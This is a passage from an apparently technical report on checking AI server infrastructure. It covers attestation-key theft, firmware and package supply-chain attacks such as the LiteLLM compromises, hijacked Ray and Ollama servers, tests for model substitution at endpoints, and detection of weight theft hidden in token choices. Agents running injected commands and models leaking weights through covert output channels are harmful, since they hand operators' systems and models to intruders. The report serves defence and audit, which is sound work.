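Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, became public shortly before TEE.fail and used a similar device on older DDR4 memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory. They always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the result with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* considers a robust hardware fix in 2026 unrealistic.

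Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem in current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD does not plan to mitigate them. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, software updates cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

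This position is reasonable for a company that guards its own data centre, since an attacker would have to open a server in a locked hall unnoticed. It is much less reassuring for a tenant that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting its provider. The provider's technicians and contractors have the access the attack requires, and they routinely open servers to replace parts.

A well-guarded building doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign reports for an unprotected machine anywhere. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor would accept these too.

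Verifiers can respond by accepting only processors that they know to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend this, or at least a check that the hardware is in a trusted cloud. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the maker, endorse the machine. These measures would stop verifiers from accepting a key from a machine in somebody's home, but they make the tenant rely on the provider's physical security and its list of processors, and confidential computing was supposed to reduce that reliance.

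Flashbots, which develops a cryptocurrency system called BuilderNet, was one of the companies whose technology the researchers attacked, and it considered the danger to its customers small. It replied that the team had attacked a test copy in a laboratory and that its live system has a different security model. That is a fair objection to claims about BuilderNet, but a stolen Intel key would be just as useful elsewhere.

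### A key stolen through software

AMD processors have a safeguard against old firmware. Each processor contains a secret seed, and the key that signs its reports depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, the processor starts from the seed and computes

*Tᵥ = H applied (255 − v) times to the seed*

where *v* is the version number. Version 10 gets the result after 245 hashes and version 11 the result after 244. Firmware with version 11's value can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can work backwards from version 10's value to version 11's. An intruder who breaks into old firmware therefore can't sign as if the processor had the new one.

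All of this depends on keeping the seed secret, since anyone who has it can calculate the value for every version. Shen and Qin extracted it on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. They needed administrator control of the host and the ability to change the firmware stored on the motherboard, but not physical access. On many servers, someone who controls the BMC can change that firmware.

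This result matters more for remote administration than TEE.fail does, because intruders and provider staff can gain the access it requires over a network. It is also narrower, because Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan processors. A tenant can therefore protect itself by refusing reports from those processors. Shen and Qin did not test GPU attestation, but a GPU attached to a Milan server would have the same weakness as in TEE.fail, because the tenant relies on the processor's attestation to trust the connection.

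Shen and Qin used two flaws. They reported the first to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first and published a notice in May. Most of the repairs they suggest would require changing the hardware or code that AMD permanently writes into the chip during manufacture, so these repairs would help future processors more than existing ones.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
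|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |
| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | Control of an EPYC Milan host and its stored firmware, with no physical access | The seed behind the processor's attestation keys |

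### Relying on the chip maker

Even if no key has been stolen, a verifier depends on the chip's maker. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three online services. One publishes signed reference values, another compares a GPU's report with them and returns a signed result, and the third shows whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The customer has to trust NVIDIA before any of these checks mean anything, so attestation cannot do what NVIDIA advertises, which is to "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

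A customer can reduce this dependence by running the comparison itself. Intel's attestation service includes a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but the verifier still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's services are unavailable, the customer must either refuse a GPU that may be healthy or accept one whose certificate NVIDIA may have revoked.

NVIDIA publishes its reference values, and the IETF's wiki describes the file for one version of the ConnectX-7's firmware. The file contains four hashes and a short configuration value, which NVIDIA explains in its documentation for the BlueField-3 but not for the ConnectX-7. NVIDIA signed the file with a key whose certificate is valid for 15 years. An owner who keeps dated copies of such files could notice if NVIDIA later changed the expected value for an old release.

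NVIDIA, or someone who stole its keys, could issue a certificate for a fake device or publish a reference value for firmware with a hidden function. Every check would then succeed. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a verifier that takes both its certificates and reference values from NVIDIA could not detect it.

According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, customers can add their own certificate chains to a BlueField-3 card alongside NVIDIA's. An operator could use them to recognise the cards it bought and reject a genuine BlueField that somebody else had swapped in. The card's measurements would still come from NVIDIA's firmware, and matching the approved hash cannot show whether that firmware was sound when NVIDIA built it.

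## What can supply-chain checks reveal?

A server can pass attestation and still contain a hidden function if somebody added it before the maker approved the firmware or built the board. Supply-chain checks look for such functions by examining how companies make, ship, repair and update a machine. They are good at finding unplanned changes and components with known faults, but much weaker against someone who can alter a product before its maker signs it.

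### From component maker to rack

Many companies and people handle a GPU server. One company designs the GPU and another usually manufactures it. A board maker solders the BMC and many other parts onto a motherboard. Firmware suppliers such as American Megatrends write code that the server's maker adapts, compiles and signs. After delivery, the operator installs software, technicians replace parts and administrators apply updates for years.

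| Stage | How a remote-control function could enter | Checks that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A designer adds a hidden circuit | Review of the design, which few buyers can get |
| Board assembly | The factory adds or swaps a part | Physical inspection against a reference board |
| Firmware build | The build system adds code that is absent from the source | An independent rebuild; firmware review |
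| Shipping | Somebody opens the server and changes a part or its firmware | Factory certificate; firmware hashes |
| Repair | A replacement board arrives with altered firmware or an old account | The same checks, plus a review of accounts |
| Software installation | The operator installs a malicious package | Hashes; build provenance |
| Updates | An intruder alters a release or publishes a false one | Signature; hash of the whole file; a waiting period |

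Intruders have far more chances at the later stages of the supply chain, because a company designs a chip once but its customers may update the server's software every week.

### Lists of parts

A bill of materials lists a product's software or hardware components, with their versions and origins. It is most useful after somebody finds a flaw in a component that many products share. For example, an operator with a bill of materials for every server could search for the vulnerable versions of MegaRAC instead of asking each maker whether it uses them.

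In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. The developers of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, told users that the attack did not affect them because LiteLLM does not install Mistral's package (LiteLLM, 2026). A bill of materials can quickly show whether a program includes an affected package.

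The supplier writes the bill of materials and can leave something out by mistake or on purpose. An ordinary bill also omits the tools used to build the product. An attacker can hide a function inside a listed component without changing the list.

A factory certificate applies the same idea to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that develops the standard for security chips called TPMs, has defined a format for it called a platform certificate. The maker lists the server's parts and any serial numbers they have, signs the list and ties it to the server's TPM. When the machine arrives, the buyer runs a program that reads the parts' details and compares them with the list. If somebody replaced a network card on the way, its serial number would probably differ from the one listed.

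The comparison relies on identifiers that the parts themselves report. A counterfeit card could report the serial number of the one it replaced, and an added chip that reports nothing would not appear. The certificate also can't reveal anything that happened before the factory signed it. Every legitimate replacement causes a mismatch, so unless the operator gets an updated certificate for each repair, its staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

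### Altered firmware that passed Supermicro's check

Signed firmware should prevent anyone but the maker from changing what a BMC runs. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that on many Supermicro boards the signature check could accept an altered file.

The BMC hashed the signed parts of a new firmware file and checked the result against Supermicro's signature. But the table listing which parts to hash was in the file itself. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that an attacker could therefore make the BMC verify genuine code while installing different code, without stealing Supermicro's key or breaking the cryptography.

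The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC, or an administrator willing to install the file. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that the attacker would gain complete control of the BMC, access to the server's main operating system and a foothold that persists after the BMC restarts. A distributor, repair shop or former administrator could have had this access before the current owner did, so the flaw matters for second-hand and repaired servers as well as those already in a rack.

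Supermicro took three attempts to fix the flaw. NVIDIA's security researchers had reported it, and Supermicro released a repair in January 2025. Ivanov's team bypassed that repair and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The Hacker News (2025) gave the two new flaws medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10. The team then bypassed the next repairs too, and Supermicro issued another set in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the new code on two boards and concluded that it had fixed the problem.

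He had two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so the flawed older releases still carry valid signatures, although other checks now block them. On one of the boards, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of a protected environment, so an intruder with full control of that system might be able to bypass the check.

The same board had a root of trust, but Ivanov's team found that it checked only the first programs to run when the BMC started, and the altered code ran after those. A buyer who read "root of trust" on the data sheet could easily have assumed that it covered everything.

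Supermicro credited Binarly, rated the last two flaws 7.2 and listed more than 100 affected boards and modules. It knew of no malicious use. In MITRE's public record for one of the 2025 flaws, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), CISA also noted no exploitation but rated the technical impact "total". Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in publicising them, but Supermicro confirmed each one. As with other BMC flaws, attacks may have gone unnoticed.

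An administrator could have caught an altered file by hashing the entire download and comparing the result with the value Supermicro publishes, a simpler check that Ivanov recommends. The two values would differ even if the BMC's own check ignored the altered part. This protects an honest administrator from a bad download, but it doesn't stop an intruder who already has the administrator's password and installs the file himself.

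### The two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the second time the malicious release had a genuine signature. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to whichever company's model the operator has chosen. Guo and Tomlinson place such gateways in the Access Zone of an AI data centre. A gateway is a valuable target because it may hold an operator's keys for many AI services.

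The first attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy and always installed the newest version without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, LiteLLM's build ran it and exposed a publishing token. On 24 March the attackers put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers download Python software. A bill of materials for LiteLLM would probably not have listed Trivy, because the scanner was never part of the finished program.

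The malware collected passwords and keys. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported that it also tried to start programs with high privileges on every server in a Kubernetes cluster, and that it could install a backdoor that fetched more software. On a cluster where this worked, the attackers would have controlled the machines as well as the data on them.

LiteLLM's public source code was clean throughout, but the package on PyPI contained malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide published by Mozilla.ai, points out that anyone who reviewed the source and assumed the package matched it was wrong. The guide adds that the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if a bug had not exposed it. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

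Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, write as LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably better, since PyPI runs the site and breaks the period down into stages. It counted more than 119,000 downloads and estimated that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes that makes roughly 258,000 installations, so

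*119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%*

of them took whatever version was newest. Downloads are not the same as infected machines, because one automated system may download a package many times a day.

LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they moved releases to a private repository, signed their container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. They also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. It also lets users see whether a release came through the project's normal process, so a package uploaded with a stolen token, as happened in March, would stand out.

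In October the attackers used the normal process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that somebody had put in a public repository by mistake in May. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the team noticed the exposed keys and marked them for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October the attackers used it to get a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. From there they took the tokens of two more engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of this theft in the repository that predated the malicious release by 11 days.

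That week the team had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. On 21 October the attackers started a release with one stolen token, approved it with another and deleted the build logs from a third account. LiteLLM's developers later wrote that their own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows at most who approved a piece of code, and this one did not, because the engineers whose accounts were used to approve the release knew nothing about it.

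Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a file. The build log for the LiteLLM container image revealed the attack because it showed that the source code came from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A program that compared the repository's name with the expected one would have rejected the image, though a person could easily miss the hyphen. The attackers had owner access, so they could perhaps have put their code in the real repository. The name would then have matched, but other developers might have seen the change.

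The October malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody opened LiteLLM. One part stole credentials, and about four and a half hours later the attackers were testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud keys. A second part kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when researchers looked on 21 October, so the attackers had a way to take control of these machines but may never have used it. The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads, citing the security company Wiz.

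| Check | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the official source code | Clean, so a reviewer would find nothing | Clean, so a reviewer would find nothing |
| Signature or publishing record | Could have exposed the attack, but LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers | Passes, because the real pipeline made the release |
| Source named in the build record | No such record to check | Fails, if the user requires the exact repository |
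| Independent rebuild from the official source | Gives a different package | Gives a different package |
| Three-day wait before installing | Avoids the attack | Avoids the attack |

Two simple habits would have protected most users both times. One is using a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package so that an installer refuses anything else. The other is waiting before installing new releases, which PyPI calls a "dependency cooldown". PyPI quarantined both sets of packages within three hours, so a user who waited three days would never have received them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends a separate process for those. It would not help against malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the waiting period.

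### Does the product match its source code?

The one check in the table that compares the code itself is the independent rebuild. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary, the file that the machine runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, compiler and settings gets exactly the same binary. The reviewer then only has to confirm that

*H(own build) = H(published file)*

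after setting aside the signature, which only the maker can add. If the two hashes match, the maker's build system added nothing that the reviewer's did not.

Most software does not reproduce this way without extra work. Compilers often record the date, the name of a folder or the order in which they read the files, and a difference in any of these changes the hash. Unless the developers remove such differences first, a reviewer can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a harmless date or a hidden function. A match doesn't rule out malicious code in the official source, which will appear in both builds, or code added by a compiler that both parties use. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler of that kind in a 1984 lecture.

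The British government learned how much this matters from its long review of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff had British security clearance and examined products that British telecoms companies used. An oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official published annual reports on the centre's work.

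Access to the source code let the staff find problems that would have been hard to see from outside. The board's 2019 report describes one release of mobile base station software that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily have left it in the others. The NCSC believed that the defects it knew of came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, but an outside attacker could exploit them just as well.

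However, the centre could not show that the code it read was the code used in British networks. Huawei's build process was so complicated and inconsistent that the staff could not reliably reproduce the shipped binaries from the source code. They could therefore have missed a function present only in the shipped product. This was a main reason the board could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, even though the centre had cleared staff and years of access. In 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions would force the company to switch to chips that would be harder to assess.

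Buyers of AI servers usually have less access than the Banbury centre did. If the maker keeps its source code secret, an independent reviewer can still study the binary, as Ivanov's team and Moore's did with BMC firmware. They found real flaws, but the work is slow, and a well-hidden function can look like an ordinary mistake. The reviewer's report should give the hash of the binary, because the next update may replace the reviewed code.

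### Bloomberg's claim about Supermicro motherboards

None of these software checks would find an extra chip on a motherboard. In October 2018, *The Big Hack*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, claimed that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro boards. The chips could supposedly reach the BMC and let attackers change what a server ran. The article relied on 17 unnamed sources and said that nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had been targets.

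Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, Apple and Amazon in unusual detail. The NCSC and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018 Supermicro told its customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its motherboards, including models it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in February 2021, this time with some named sources. Supermicro rejected that article too.

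Bloomberg's claim remains unproven. Nobody has publicly shown an altered board, an X-ray of one or a recording of its traffic. If thousands of such servers had been in use, somebody would probably have kept one, and independent researchers have had years to look. A secret investigation could explain some of this lack of evidence, but hardly all of it. The attack is technically possible, since the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a similar implant on a Supermicro board in late 2018. His demonstration suggests that inspection is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that China did what Bloomberg described.

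Inspectors usually start by photographing both sides of a board and comparing it with a reference board they trust. X-rays can reveal parts underneath other components. Manufacturers substitute parts for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage, so an inspector needs the hardware bill of materials to tell a new supplier's capacitor from a part that should not be there. Finding a hidden circuit inside a chip is much harder and often requires removing the chip's layers one at a time, which destroys the chip.

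### How many boards to inspect

Because inspection is slow, an owner will usually examine only a sample. Suppose that 10 of a cluster's 10,000 boards have an added chip, and an inspector who never misses one examines 300 at random. Each altered board has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

*1 − (1 − 300/10,000)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%*

The inspector would more likely than not find nothing.

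| Boards inspected | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,600 | 95% |

A clean sample of 300 still makes it unlikely that 100 or more boards have the chip, because the inspector would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is only weak evidence against a smaller, more selective attack. If a single board were altered, the inspector would have a 3% chance of finding it in a sample of 300, and would have to check 9,500 boards to raise that chance to 95%.

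If inspectors recognise an altered board only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 26% to 14%, and reaching 95% takes about 5,200 boards instead of 2,600. A larger sample helps only if the inspection can reveal the change. If the extra circuit is inside a chip that looks normal from outside, inspectors could examine all 10,000 boards and find nothing.

Random sampling also treats every board as equally important, although some are more useful to an attacker than others. One altered management server could give access to thousands of GPU servers, so an owner should inspect all the management servers and sample the rest. Some checks, such as comparing firmware hashes and factory certificates, are easy enough to run on every machine. If one gives an odd result, the inspector should open that board first.

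## How can users tell who controls a model-serving endpoint?

Most people who use a large AI model have no access to the boards or firmware of the machines that run it. They reach the model through a model-serving endpoint, the network address where a deployed model receives requests and returns outputs. Even a company that builds a product on an endpoint may be unable to inspect any of the machines behind it.

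### From request to answer

A request first reaches a gateway such as LiteLLM, which checks the customer's key and passes the request to a serving engine, a program such as vLLM or Ollama. The engine loads the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from files in storage and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs on GPU nodes, the servers that do the arithmetic.

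| Who controls | Read prompts | Replace the model | Alter answers | Steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway | Yes | Yes, by sending requests elsewhere | Yes | Not directly |
| The serving engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from memory |
| The model files | No | Yes, with permission to write | Only by changing the model | Yes |
| A GPU node | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Confidential computing can weaken the kind of control described in the last row, but not the kind in the first. An intruder in the gateway can read and rewrite all the traffic passing through it, even if the GPU nodes pass every attestation check. The gateway may also belong to a reseller that forwards requests to another company. The endpoint's web certificate shows who controls the domain name, which is little evidence of who runs the GPUs.

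### When an agent acts on the answer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its servers. When a disk fills up, the agent queries a model, which recommends deleting some old logs. An intruder in the gateway changes the answer by adding a command that creates an administrator account. An engineer might wonder what the account was for, but the agent may run the command within a second, using its own valid credentials.

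Agents usually act through tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and the agent's software carries it out. Whoever can alter the model's answers can therefore use any tool the agent is allowed to use. An intruder at the endpoint may gain control of another company's machines without logging in to them. That company can limit the damage by giving the agent few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

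### Exposed Ollama servers

Attackers don't need to break into some endpoints because their owners have left them open. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes how security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, an internet-scanning company, to find such servers. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

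That total is cumulative, so it doesn't mean that 175,000 servers were open at once. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 13% of all hosts, or 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. This smaller group is a better guide to how many servers a stranger could use regularly. The scans may also have counted some machines more than once, because many hosts were on home or telecoms networks, where addresses often change.

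More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, weak authentication and internet exposure the most serious risk it found. However, the share of hosts that could do real damage is probably lower, because advertising tool calling shows only that the model can write a tool request, not that anybody has connected a tool to carry it out.

A stranger who uses an open server gets free computing while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server can search company documents, the stranger may also be able to retrieve their contents. The study measured exposure and did not count hijacked hosts. It also mostly covers small machines, since the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters and 72% of the compressed formats used only 4 bits per weight.

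### Hijacked Ray clusters

There is direct evidence that attackers have hijacked Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster. Its job interface runs whatever code it receives without requiring a login. Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability, because they designed Ray for closed networks and tell users to secure the network. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2023-48022 but has no direct fix.

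The security company Oligo first reported attacks on Ray servers in March 2024. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) described a new campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and was run by different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who wrote the paper, put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. This figure comes from Shodan and includes some decoys. They confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised but gave no total, so 230,000 is not a count of hijacked clusters.

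One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency on the clusters they compromised, often using only about 60% of a machine's processors to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. An operator who compared the dashboard with readings from the GPU itself would have noticed the difference.

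The attackers could also see users' requests, application code and proprietary models on the machines they controlled. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole database passwords, and that one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. It is less clear whether anybody copied the models. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its researchers watched the attackers' programs running and got the attackers' GitLab and GitHub accounts closed. The attackers opened a new GitHub account within two hours.

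### Same model, same operator, no reader

A customer might not notice that an endpoint has been hijacked, because the intruder can leave the model running and just read the traffic. Users therefore need separate evidence that the endpoint runs the advertised model, that the expected company operates it, and that nobody else is reading the requests.

| Check | Advertised model? | Expected operator? | Nobody else reading? |
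|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing its answers with a trusted copy's | Evidence for the requests tested | No evidence | No evidence |
| Rerunning past requests with the same random numbers | Stronger evidence for the requests rerun | No evidence | No evidence |
| Checking a signed report before sending the request | Yes, if the report covers the model's weights | Only which hardware and software answered | Evidence about that server, but not about a gateway that decrypts the request first |

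The first two checks would give the same result if a thief ran a perfect copy of the model in another country.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Users of an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can run their own copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. The answers won't be identical, because models normally choose each token partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared sets of answers statistically. For two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token or character, then calculated

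*D = match within the copy's answers + match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × match between the two sets*

using the average match in each case. If all three averages are 12, *D* is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the two sets look alike. If the averages are 12, 14 and 10, *D* is 6. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, and flagged 11. If all 31 had served the unmodified models, the expected number of false alarms would have been about 0.3, so most of the differences were surely real. Each audit cost less than $1.

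An endpoint may be flagged because the provider compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings, so a flag doesn't prove that the provider was dishonest or that someone hijacked the endpoint. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

Newer tests try to tolerate harmless differences and still catch a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

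*z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation*

Suppose the expected surprise is 40 with a standard deviation of 5. An answer that scores 58 has a *z* of 3.6, above the cutoff of 3. The tester adjusts for the provider's apparent temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because a legitimate change in that setting affects the whole batch. The tester then counts the answers that still exceed the cutoff.

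The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. One audit took 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes on a GPU. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no substitutions once the researchers had recalibrated them to allow for the same range of honest settings. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older tests, which were not designed to detect such small substitutions.

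With ordinary user settings, the new test never detected the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, at a 10% substitution rate. At a 25% rate, it detected that release only 7% of the time. But it detected the same older release from another provider 69% of the time at the 10% rate, so a good result against one copy of a substitute may not carry over to another.

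The number of requests needed depends on how often the operator cheats. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the formula

*m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)*

where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the wrong model, *q* is the chance that one such answer gives the substitution away, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing it. If *ε* is 10%, *q* is 30% and *δ* is 5%, the tester needs about 100 requests. If the operator alters one answer in 10,000, the number rises to about 100,000. The calculation is useful only when *q* is clearly above the test's false-alarm rate, which was about 5% in that study.

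An intruder who wants to mislead one company's agent can alter only the answers sent to that company. Requests from other customers would not reveal this, however many were sent. An operator who recognises test prompts can also route them to the real model, so tests are harder to detect if the prompts resemble normal work and come from an ordinary account.

Closed models are harder to test because users have no copy to compare with. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, tested 16 commercial endpoints. The researchers recorded each reference fingerprint through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, with the provider fixed. This is practical, but it relies on the reference being genuine. If the reference provider had already replaced the model, the fingerprint would belong to the replacement.

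### Rerunning requests with the same random numbers

A verifier can check individual answers much more closely if it knows which random numbers the server used. Computers produce these numbers from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the server and the verifier use the same seed, so they should choose almost the same tokens.

In the sampling method they study, the model gives every possible next token a score, the computer adds noise from the seed, and the highest total wins. At a temperature of 1, it might look like this:

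| Next token | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "close" | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "delete" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The server should return "close". If it returns "open", the gap is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and if it returns "delete", the gap is 1.7. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload, which can reverse a near tie but is very unlikely to explain a gap of 1.7. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest servers.

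In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the full version almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and on one model the main version of the test could not reliably detect a small rise in temperature when the honest servers used different types of GPU. The verifier needs to check only a random sample, and it can process a whole finished answer in one pass, which is about three to five times more efficient than generating it again.

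This method requires the model's weights, the provider's exact sampling procedure and a way to set the seed. Outsiders can therefore use it on open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to run the check itself. At temperature zero the server always picks the highest-scoring token, so users don't need a seed and can already spot-check some providers. But a dishonest provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

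The result of verification also depends on who supplies the record of the request. Suppose an intruder in the gateway adds a hidden instruction to a customer's prompt. The answer will match if the verifier uses the provider's log, which contains the altered prompt, but the difference should show up if the verifier uses the customer's own copy.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder on a GPU node may try to steal the model's weights without opening a suspicious connection, by hiding them in the large amounts of text the endpoint already sends out. A choice between two equally plausible words can carry one hidden bit. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) limit this leak by having a verifier recompute the model's outputs. If the verifier would accept *k* tokens at some position, the intruder can hide at most log₂(*k*)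 bits there, which is zero when it would accept only one.

A rough example shows the effect. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so an answer of 500 tokens could carry about 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits if nobody checked it. In these experiments, rounding left the choice open at only about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those, the same answer could carry

*500 × 0.02 × log₂(2) = 10 bits*

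For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues report that their verifier cut the possible leak to below 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

The verification method is meant to work even if an intruder controls the server, every answer it sends and the users' prompts. It requires that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of messages, and does not know which answers the verifier will check. The verification server and its logs must also be trustworthy. As with central logs, these assumptions are reasonable only if different people run the verifier, on machines separate from the model server.

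The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% about one in 20 such answers would contain a false alarm.

In a follow-up study, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* turned the 2025 paper's rule into an alarm that sounds at the first "dangerous" token. The alarm went off on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The study tested only one simple way to use the rule, since the 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence over time.

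The new method starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer. Suppose 5% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 5.75 after a suspicious answer and by 0.75 after a normal one. For an honest server the average factor is

*0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1*

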